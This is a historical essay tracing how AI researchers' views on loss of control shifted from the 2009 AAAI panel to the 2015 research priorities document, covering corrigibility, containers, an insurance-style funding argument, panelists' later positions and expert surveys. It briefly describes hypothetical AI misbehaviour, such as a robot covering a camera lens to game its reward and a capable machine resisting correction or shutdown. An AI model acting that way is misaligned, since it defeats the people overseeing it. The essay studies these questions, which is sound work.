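An applicant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program cited the document and proposed to improve toy models of corrigible agents. The applicant compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket equation, which describes how a rocket moves in ideal conditions and was a useful step towards understanding real ones. The comparison fairly describes what such models can offer if advanced AI resembles the idealised agents closely enough for the results to apply.

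"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" named other subgoals that would be useful for almost any task, such as acquiring information and gaining protection from interference. It suggested studying goals of limited scope, and systems that give much less weight to distant rewards than to immediate ones. For example, a robot designed to maximize reward over only the next ten minutes would have little reason to secure a ten-year supply of electricity.

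### The other long-term problems

The long-term problem in verification is how to check a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. The mathematician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a machine will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is reliable. If both reason by the same rules, the machine comes close to having to prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could solve this problem.

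In its discussion of validity, the research priorities document expressed doubt that anyone could write down human values directly. Even translating the law literally into a utility function was far beyond existing techniques, and the result would work badly because legislators expect people to interpret the law flexibly. The document compared the problem of rewarding a machine for good results to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. If a camera scores the vacuum cleaner on how clean the floor looks, a clever enough robot might cover the lens. The document therefore favoured research on machines that learn what people value, including the inverse reinforcement learning that Russell had described in his talk.

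For security, the research priorities document proposed "containers" in which researchers could run an AI system that might misbehave elsewhere. In his talk, Russell had been more doubtful about sealing off a useful system. The document suggested that if no general-purpose container worked, engineers might do better to design the container and the AI together.

### A gap in a quotation

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discussed the intelligence explosion at the end of its long-term section and gave no opinion on how likely it was. It noted that past and current projects had considered research on the subject potentially valuable for keeping control of AI, and quoted two of them, the 2009 panel and the Stanford study that Horvitz started in 2014.

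In the first quotation, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" keeps the panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion but replaces the rest of Horvitz and Selman's sentence with an ellipsis. The omitted part includes the panel's skepticism about large-scale loss of control, so a reader of the paper's section on control would not learn that the panel doubted the risk that section discusses.

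The cut could be innocent, since the paragraph is about the intelligence explosion, an ellipsis marks the cut, and the quotation still begins with the panel's skepticism. The cut was already in the January version and remained in AI Magazine's, although both of the panel's chairs had given feedback. But "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also ends the quotation just before the panel's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Both omissions made the document look more like the "natural continuation" of the panel's work that it was presented as.

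### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues argued that even a small probability of AI soon surpassing people at most cognitive tasks would justify "a modest investment", as it does with home insurance. They did not try to show that this would happen. They acknowledged that researchers' estimates varied widely but wrote, without citing a survey, that few would confidently call the chance negligible. To show how badly experts can misjudge such things, they cited Ernest Rutherford's remark about atomic energy and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

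The homeowner's probability is the chance of a disaster, whereas theirs is the chance that AI research will succeed. To get from one to the other, the argument needs two more numbers. Let *p* be the chance that very capable AI arrives in the period that matters, *q* the chance that people then lose control of it, *r* the fraction of that danger the research would remove, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the research. In terms of expected value, the research is worth funding if

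*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the winners of its 2015 competition were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. We can use that $7 million as the cost. The other figures below are invented, including a loss of $100 trillion, which is somewhat more than the world economy produced in a year at the time.

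| Assumption | *p* | *q* | *r* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | $500 million |
| Very capable AI is much less likely | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | $10 million |
| Loss of control is much less likely | 5% | 0.01% | 0.1% | $500,000 |
| The research does not help | 5% | 10% | 0% | $0 |

With the starting figures, the grants are worth about 70 times what they cost. They would still pay for themselves if the chance of very capable AI were only one in a thousand. The research priorities document is therefore right that *p* can be small, at least if the other numbers are not also tiny.

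But a skeptic may object to one of those other numbers. A researcher who expects very capable AI but thinks people will easily control it has a low *q*, and the insurance argument gives no reason to raise it. The document's case for a higher *q* is its argument about shutdown, which describes how loss of control could happen but doesn't estimate how often it would.

The effect of the research, *r*, is harder still to estimate. An insurance policy pays a known sum after a fire, but safety research is meant to prevent harm, and in 2015 the systems it was meant to make safe had not been designed. Researchers could have spent years on the wrong kind of system, or helped others build dangerous systems sooner, in which case *r* would be negative. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" partly addresses this problem by recommending some work, such as verified software,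 that would be useful even if very capable AI never arrived.

The comparison with insurance is more about avoiding ruin than about expected value. Suppose a $300,000 house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $300, but an insurer with staff to pay might charge $400. The owner loses money on average but buys the policy because losing the house would be ruinous. This arguably strengthens the case for safety research, since humanity could not recover from some kinds of loss of control, but it is a different reason from the expected-value calculation.

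Very large losses cause another difficulty. If the loss is a thousand times greater, a one in a million chance of very capable AI is enough to justify the same $7 million. By this reasoning, someone could demand money to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe by claiming that the loss would be large enough. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presumably uses "non-negligible" to exclude such cases, but it does not suggest a threshold.

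Finally, the calculation compares the research only with doing nothing. A funder could instead spend the money on another danger, or wait until the design of advanced AI is clearer. Waiting would be sensible if researchers could count on years of warning, but the story about Rutherford suggests they can't always.

These objections matter less when the sums are small. In 2015, GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the new grants greatly increased the field's funding while remaining a tiny expense for the world. Someone who doubted both *q* and *r* might still have thought it worth $7 million to learn more about them. The same argument would not support stopping AI research, which would cost vastly more and which the research priorities document did not call for.

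The 2009 panelists had already accepted similar reasoning about criminal uses of AI. Russell and colleagues applied it to machines that might surpass people.

### The two texts side by side

| | Interim report, 2009 | Research priorities document, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of loss of control | "Overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control; "low likelihood" of radical outcomes | No estimate; the chance of very capable AI need only be "non-negligible" |
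| Urgency | "Relatively graceful, ongoing progress", unlike the urgent problem facing biologists in 1975 | Progress makes the research "timely"; no deadline |
| Audience | Scientists and the public, with advice to reassure people outside the field | Mainly researchers choosing what to work on, in AI and other disciplines |
| Research requested | Verification, a better definition of "intelligence explosion", privacy, cooperation between people and machines, security, law and ethics | Most of the same topics, plus employment, the learning of human values, corrigibility, containers and self-modifying systems |
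| Sources cited | No reference list; names Kurzweil and Asimov | More than eighty references, including Good, Vinge, Bostrom, MIRI and the interim report |

The two texts differ most clearly in how they justify research. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman judged the danger unlikely but still recommended some research. In 2015, Russell and colleagues did not say whether the danger was likely or unlikely, and argued that the research was worth doing either way.

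"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mentions the public mainly as people experts should consult about matters such as autonomous weapons and the ethics of self-driving cars. It does not repeat the 2009 panel's advice to reassure the public, nor does it tell outsiders to be alarmed.

### What the panel had already recommended

Verification is the clearest continuity between the two documents. Horvitz and Selman had given it one sentence, which Russell and colleagues expanded into a research programme, citing existing software projects as examples and explaining why learning systems are harder to verify than ordinary programs.

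Both texts also cover security, privacy and law, though their tone on security differs slightly. The panel found it "not difficult to imagine" malware that could learn, while "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" said attackers would probably use AI.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" drew on several 2009 panelists for ideas as well as feedback. It cites work by at least six: Horvitz, Selman, Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Diana Spears. Etzioni and a colleague had warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Ng had written a paper with Russell in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, so one of the main proposals for giving machines human values came partly from a 2009 panelist. Ramez Naam listed Ng among the skeptics in 2015.

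The 2015 document omits some of the panel's recommendations. It does not repeat the request for machines that can explain themselves, even though explanations would help an owner notice a badly chosen goal. It also does not mention the panel's concern about machines that imitate feelings.

### What was new in 2015

The document's long section on employment was new to the published advice, but the field had discussed the subject before. Russell and colleagues cited an article on AI, employment and income that Nils Nilsson published in AAAI's magazine in 1984.

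The larger addition was an explanation of how a machine could escape control without malice or a sudden leap in intelligence. The panel had wanted to minimise "unexpected outcomes", which could include the results of a badly chosen goal, but its chairs did not discuss how a machine might pursue such a goal against its owner's wishes. Validity, corrigibility, containers and the pursuit of resources were all new to the published advice in 2015.

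Part of the reason is that the literature had grown. The research priorities document cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and at least six MIRI technical reports, all published in 2014, too late for the panelists to have read them. But Omohundro had presented his argument about the subgoals of AI systems at a conference in 2007, and the essays by Good and Vinge were much older. When the panel met in February 2009, it could have considered why a machine might resist shutdown, but the interim report gives no indication of whether it did.

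## The 2009 panelists in 2015

The interim report and the research priorities document had different authors, so it is fairer to test whether opinions changed by following the twenty-five panelists, whom AAAI chose six years before the open letter.

### Conference, letter and grants

The table below takes the panelists from AAAI's list, the conference guests from the biographies that the Future of Life Institute published, and the early signatories from *AI Magazine*'s printing of the institute's letter. The grant information comes from the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), which names only each project's lead investigator. The last column covers 2013 to 2016, and a dash means the panelist made no known public statement about loss of control in those years.

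| Panelist | At the conference | Early signatory | FLI grant in 2015 | Public position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Craig Boutilier | No | No | No | – |
| Greg Cooper | No | No | No | – |
| Tom Dean | No | No | No | – |
| Tom Dietterich | Yes | Yes | $200,000 | Doubted an intelligence explosion; wanted research on loss of control |
| Oren Etzioni | No | Yes | No | Skeptical |
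| Barbara Grosz | No | No | No | – |
| Eric Horvitz | No | Yes | No | Did not expect it; wanted research on it |
| Toru Ishida | No | No | No | – |
| Sarit Kraus | No | No | No | Joint report of 2016: no imminent threat |
| Alan Mackworth | No | Yes | No | – |
| David McAllester | No | No | No | Thought it prudent to consider "friendly AI" |
| Sheila McIlraith | No | No | No | – |
| Tom Mitchell | Yes | Yes | No | – |
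| Andrew Ng | No | No | No | Skeptical |
| David Parkes | Yes | Yes | $200,000 | Joint report of 2016: no imminent threat |
| Edwina Rissland | No | No | No | – |
| Bart Selman | Yes | Yes | $24,950 | Wanted safeguards in AI systems |
| Diana Spears | No | No | No | – |
| Peter Stone | No | No | No | Joint report of 2016: no imminent threat |
| Milind Tambe | No | No | No | Joint report of 2016: no imminent threat |
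| Sebastian Thrun | No | No | No | – |
| Manuela Veloso | No | No | $200,000 | – |
| David Waltz | Died in 2012 | – | – | – |
| Michael Wellman | No | No | $200,000 | – |

Five panelists went to Puerto Rico, eight were early signatories and five led projects that FLI funded. Dietterich, Parkes and Selman did all three. The "Stone" among the early signatories is Thomas Stone, a co-founder of the company PredictionIO, not the panelist Peter Stone.

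After Waltz's death, 24 panelists could have signed, and eight of them, a third, were early signatories. AI Magazine printed only the earliest names, so any of the other sixteen may have signed later.

All five panelists who went to San Juan signed the letter early, compared with three of the nineteen who did not go. One of those three, Horvitz, sat on the conference's scientific committee. The letter circulated in San Juan, so guests could easily sign it. The organisers may also have invited people they expected to agree.

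The panelists who had presented the 2009 findings in public were also more likely to sign the 2015 letter. Horvitz, Selman and six colleagues briefed the field's main conference in July 2009, according to IJCAI. Five of the seven who were still alive in 2015 were early signatories, compared with three of the other seventeen panelists. The conclusions they had presented were skeptical, but many reporters took the letter for a warning. These signatories may have changed their minds, or they may simply have been the panelists most interested in the subject.

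### What a missing signature can show

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan were not early signatories, but both won FLI grants six months later. Veloso also discussed the programme on public radio with Max Tegmark and Dietterich, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Veloso and Wellman therefore probably did not stay off the early list out of hostility to FLI or its cause.

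Veloso's project was about explaining the behaviour of complex AI systems, which the 2009 panel had wanted but the research priorities document had left out. Wellman studied threats that AI poses to the financial system. Parkes applied mechanism design to the architecture of AI systems. Mechanism design means choosing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result. The five panelists' projects received about $825,000, nearly 12 per cent of the $7.1 million that FLI awarded.

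Barbara Grosz and Sheila McIlraith signed a different FLI letter in 2015, the call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for such a ban, named them among its notable female signatories. Since they were evidently willing to support an FLI letter, perhaps nobody had shown them the earlier one in its first days. Or they may have cared about weapons but been unconvinced by the rest of FLI's programme.

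Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's self-driving car, had joined a public discussion of the long-term question before FLI existed. In August 2013 he was one of five speakers on "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", a panel that Stuart Russell chaired at IJCAI, the field's main conference. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who also spoke, remembered about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. She posted the speakers' slides, with their permission, in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). Russell put the same question to the guests in San Juan 17 months later.

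A missing name reveals little about a panelist's views, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that half of the panelists worried about loss of control, and that half of each group saw the letter in its first days. The letter's requests are modest, so suppose also that 90 per cent of the worried panelists who saw it signed, as did 60 per cent of the others who saw it. The early list would then include 45 per cent of the worried panelists and 30 per cent of the rest. The chance that a panelist was worried would be 44 per cent for those missing from the list and 60 per cent for those on it, compared with 50 per cent before anyone checked.

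Margaret Boden's case shows how hard a signature is to interpret. She attended the conference, signed the letter and was an adviser to CSER, but in the same year she estimated that in two decades AI had come only 5 per cent of the way to human-level ability. The panelists' statements are more useful than the list of signatories, although only a minority of the panelists left any.

### Selman on why opinion had shifted

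In San Juan, Selman gave reasons for the change of sentiment he had noticed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The main one was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

Researchers had spent decades developing methods for reasoning, search, planning and decision-making, but had assumed that the program would be given a description of its surroundings. A planning program could work out how to tidy a room if someone told it where every object was, but a robot could not find the objects itself. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind".

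Once a machine can see and hear, many of these older methods become useful at the same time. Selman thought this also addressed the symbol-grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a program come to refer to things in the world. His example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared body of knowledge for household robots. A robot learns from video to recognise what people are doing, anticipates what they will do next, and plans sequences of hundreds of actions. Selman expected further integration of perception, learning, inference and planning to be a "game changer".

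He also discussed deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Selman took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly that progress in AI depends on computing power. He pointed out that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had moved away from neural networks. Other factors in AI's progress were data from large numbers of people online, which helped machines learn how humans see the world, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

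These are all reasons to expect capable machines sooner. They undermine the closest thing to an argument in the 2009 report, which was that AI was making graceful and somewhat disappointing progress. But they don't directly bear on whether people could control such machines. A researcher could accept everything Selman said about perception and still consider a large-scale loss of control unlikely.

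The unexpected success of neural networks is also a reason to trust the field's forecasts less, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

Selman did not claim that human-level AI was close. He considered common sense and a deeper understanding of language important unknowns, and illustrated them with a sentence he credited to Etzioni, in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it was made of Styrofoam". People immediately understand that "it" is the table because they know Styrofoam is weak. A program that relies only on grammar cannot determine whether "it" is the table or the ball.

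Selman also said there was "no consensus on what should be done", although more researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching. He thought the most promising step was for researchers to agree on safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits. Designers might prove in advance that the system will respect certain constraints, though he acknowledged that new or unpredictable environments are hard to describe. Or they might add a separate AI module to monitor the system as it runs, which would work only if the module could detect problems in a system that might be more capable than itself. The panel had already recommended research on verification in 2009, so Selman's preferred remedy had changed less than his sense of how soon people might need it.

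### Horvitz and the One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz proposed a century-long study of AI to Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted in June. He thought many of the questions from 2008 and 2009 were too difficult for a single panel. Under his plan, a standing committee with rotating members would recruit a new study panel every five years. Each panel would spend about a year assessing AI and its effects on society, and Stanford would keep the reports and deliberations in a public archive. Tom Mitchell joined the standing committee.

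In the founding memo, Horvitz suggested eighteen topics, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He and Selman had presented this in 2009 as a concern of lay people, science fiction writers and futurists, but in 2014 he noted that scientists had raised it too. He also distinguished a "slow, insidious course of refinement" from a rapid evolution towards a singularity, a difference that the interim report had not discussed.

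The 2009 report had called radical outcomes unlikely, but Horvitz now asked whether they were possible, how they might come about and what people could do to prevent them. He also asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. This was a clearer request for research on the subject than the panel had made, and it came before FLI's conference.

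But Horvitz was not very worried himself. He wrote that delays in bringing useful AI to healthcare, education and transportation would probably continue to outweigh the concerns people had raised. He thought anxieties deserved attention "even if they are unwarranted". Studies could reduce them, in his view, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He also asked whether fear of losing control could slow or stop valuable research. He still shared the panel's interest in reassuring the public, but he no longer assumed what a study would find.

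After the 2009 panel, Horvitz told a radio interviewer that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity. In January 2015, the month the letter appeared, he told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. He may have become more confident, although the singularity and loss of control are different questions. In a 2017 editorial for the journal *Science*, reprinted by the Computing Community Consortium (2017), he wrote that fears of superintelligence and loss of control echoed "age-old stories". He had signed the letter third, but there is no sign in these statements that he had come to expect what the panel doubted.

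The study published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. Peter Stone chaired the seventeen-member panel that wrote it. He and four other members, Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe, had served on the 2009 panel. The new panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. This is weaker than the 2009 conclusion, because it covers only imminent threats and the panel was looking ahead only about fifteen years. Parkes, who had signed the letter, and Stone, who was not an early signatory, both put their names to this finding.

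### Dietterich and Horvitz on loss of control

Dietterich, president of AAAI in 2015, left no known statement of his own from 2009. Two weeks after the letter became public, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) responded in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* to "several luminaries" who had called AI a threat to humanity. They described AI's everyday uses in navigation, speech recognition and medicine, and remarked that new technologies naturally produce new anxieties.

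Dietterich and Horvitz gave a fuller account in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), published that October in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. They thought the field had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. They also observed that most of the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came from outside computer science. The chairs had made a similar observation in 2009.

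But they did offer an argument against the intelligence explosion, which the interim report had not done. They cited Good and called the process an "intelligence chain reaction", close to the term McAllester had used in 2009. Like Michael Littman earlier that year, they argued from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. They believed that such a process conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the subject.

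Suppose a machine must choose between two options at each step of a plan, and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. A plan of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. A machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more steps in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If every important problem were like this, each generation of machines would gain little from extra speed, and the chain reaction would die out.

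The argument is weaker for problems that allow shortcuts or where a good answer is enough. People make plans without checking every combination, so a machine might surpass them by finding better shortcuts. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had explored the question in depth with formal methods, and that machines improving their own designs might still make "significant jumps in competencies". Selman's small FLI grant funded a project that appears closely related, on what computational complexity implies for scaling up AI systems.

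The chairs of the 2009 panel had expressed skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control in the same sentence. In their article, Dietterich and Horvitz described how loss of control could happen without an explosion. They imagined an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesize biologically active molecules. Without careful human oversight, they wrote, it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

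Dietterich and Horvitz therefore wanted computer scientists to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even if the two judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They may have judged the risks that way, or may have meant only that the research would be worthwhile for someone who did. They also called for deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else might cause "even temporary losses of control", and for new safety practices if the risk proved significant.

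They nevertheless considered nearer problems more important, and identified five:

- bugs in AI software;
- cyberattacks, including attempts to manipulate a system's training data;
- systems that carry out instructions too literally;
- confusion when control passes between people and machines;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

The 2009 report had left out the last of these. Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages.

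They named the third problem after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Their example was a speeding self-driving car, much like Russell's. They considered many stories about out-of-control superintelligences to be variations on the same mistake, and Russell largely shares that view.

They described the solution differently from Russell. They wanted machines to work out what people intend, ask for directions when unsure and "always be open for feedback". They did not address Russell's argument that a capable machine with the wrong goal might resist correction, but they suggested a monitoring process that could check a system's behaviour against its designer's intentions and intervene.

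They asked computer scientists to keep "an open, two-way channel" with the public about concerns and remedies as well as opportunities. They did not repeat the 2009 advice to reassure the public.

Dietterich remained most interested in ordinary failures. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, the accompanying video from Communications of the ACM, he said the big challenge was to make systems robust to "unknown unknowns", and gave the example of a medical system faced with a patient who has a new disease. His FLI project on detecting and explaining anomalies fits this interest. He told Etopia News (2015) that AAAI welcomed the FLI grants because one of the association's purposes was to promote the responsible application of AI.

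### Ng, Etzioni and McAllester

Andrew Ng was at Asilomar in 2009. By 2015 he had moved from Google to the Chinese search company Baidu, and he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is mainly about timing, since Mars could one day be overpopulated, and it implies that preparation can wait until the problem is close. Russell and Horvitz did not accept that. Selman gave the success of neural networks as the main reason for the change in sentiment, but Ng had worked on them for years, so that success did not worry everyone who knew about it.

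Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was also skeptical, mainly because he denied that intelligence gives a machine goals of its own, and less because of timing. He still signed early. In 2016 he was still arguing against the alarm, and he polled fellow researchers to support his view.

McAllester, who was not an early signatory, took the long-term danger more seriously than either of them. He complained in 2014, when writing about "friendly AI", that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". He thought it more rational to admit that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, had once told him it would take between five and five hundred years.

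McAllester argued that this uncertainty made it prudent to consider how to keep AI friendly. In 2009 he had said he was trying his hardest to bring about an AI chain reaction, without mentioning any need for precautions. By May 2015 the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review had also quoted him calling machines of potentially infinite intelligence an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He had probably become more cautious, although he may have had the same worries in 2009 and not mentioned them.

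He was still fairly optimistic, and expected the early stages of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, to be safe. Researchers could use those early systems to test approaches to friendliness, including one he called the "servant mission", and would then have time to think about the more dangerous systems to come. This plan requires the safe period to last long enough for the tests, and a rapid chain reaction like the one he had thought possible in 2009 could cut it short.

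## Surveys of AI researchers before and after 2015

Surveys can help show whether opinion changed in the wider field, beyond the panelists and conference guests, although each survey's sample was skewed in its own way.

### Polls from 1972 to 2009

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted one of the oldest polls, questioning 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, a more direct question about control than most later polls asked. According to his brief summary, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Michie did not report how many of the 67 answered, but a large minority of those who did took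 the risk seriously 37 years before the AAAI panel reported its skepticism.

No one surveyed mainstream AI researchers on such a question in 2009. The nearest evidence is a vote on timing at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI. The audience included many prominent researchers, among them all the living participants of the original 1956 meeting, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". This fits the 2009 panel's description of slow progress, but does not show what the voters thought such machines would do.

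Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, did ask about harm. In March 2009, only weeks after the panel met at Asilomar, they surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people trying to build artificial general intelligence. All but four were doing AI research, though six were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation well enough to pass as human.

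The participants then estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the United States military or a profit-seeking company. Four of the 21 put it above 60 per cent in all three cases. Opinions varied widely, and the answers mix loss of control with deliberate misuse, because some respondents worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it.

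Goertzel and his co-authors concluded that the possibility of human-level AI "just around the corner" was not a fringe belief. The answers of 21 people at a conference devoted to building it are poor evidence for that, and AI Impacts thinks the respondents were probably highly selected for optimism about timing. Goertzel's team also claimed that its results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth vote, in which 82 per cent had said "more than 50 years" or "never". But the survey shows that some working AI researchers were seriously worried in early 2009. AAAI's panel either did not include such people or did not report their views.

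### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 is the best source on opinion shortly before the open letter, provided that the reader looks at its four groups separately. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that it would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then asked respondents to suppose that it would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

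| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Probability of "extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
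| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome as about one in three. That is the average for all 170 replies, 72 of which came from the conferences on general intelligence. Among the most-cited authors, the average was 21 per cent. Without the general-intelligence group, the average probability of an existential catastrophe would drop from 18 per cent to about 12. The two groups of mostly technical researchers were clearly less worried than the other two.

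The most-cited authors matter most here because they were listed for how often other researchers cited them, not for an interest in the future of AI. They answered in 2013, before FLI existed and before Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*. On average, they already gave existential catastrophe about one chance in twelve if machines reached the human level. They also doubted that a sudden leap would follow, giving a median probability of 5 per cent that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of that point and 50 per cent within thirty years.

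These figures come from only 29 people, and the other 71 may have thought differently. The invitation named Bostrom's forthcoming book, which may have put off people who considered the subject silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tested for bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited list, and three then responded. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. This is mildly reassuring, but two answers are far too few to rule out a bias.

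### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, a 2009 panelist and an early signatory of the letter, objected to Bostrom's use of surveys like this one and arranged his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41 per cent) replied. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

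None of the Fellows chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni argued that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They objected mainly that he had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the people who saw no danger. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same reasoning people should ignore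 the catastrophic risks of climate change, since those too are mostly more than 25 years away.

They were right that the poll measures only expectations about timing. Their claim that its results were entirely consistent with Bostrom's is mostly correct. A Fellow who shared the median views of the most-cited authors would have expected human-level machines around 2050, with only an even chance of superintelligence in the following thirty years, and so would have chosen "more than 25 years". The quarter of Fellows who said "never" are harder to reconcile with Bostrom's results, because only 4 per cent of his respondents had said that the probability of high-level machine intelligence would never reach one half. The gap may exist because superintelligence is a higher bar, but the Fellows may also have been more skeptical than Bostrom's respondents.

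Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, but did not respond to the point that his data were about something else.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

A larger survey that spring did include questions about the danger. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, and participants were paid, so people without strong views had some reason to take part. FLI helped fund the survey, and one of its five authors, Owain Evans, had attended the Puerto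 Rico conference.

Grace and her co-authors used Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher standard for it, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years.

Respondents again assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. The median respondent gave 20 per cent to "extremely good" and 5 per cent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5 per cent figure resembles *q* in the insurance calculation, the chance of losing control once very capable AI arrives, but it also covers disasters people cause on purpose. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace found it notable that scientists gave their own project a one in twenty chance of an outcome near human extinction.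 She added that this answer might only reflect people's difficulty with small probabilities.

Most respondents doubted an intelligence explosion, as the 2009 panel had. The survey described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half of the respondents put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 40 per cent or lower, and 29 per cent put it above 60 per cent.

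The survey also quoted Russell's argument from his San Juan talk that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous, and collected researchers' responses to it.

| Question | Replies |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem, 11%; not important, 19%; moderately important, 31%; very important, 34%; among the most important in the field, 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less, 22%; less, 41%; as valuable, 28%; more, 7%; much more, 1.4% |
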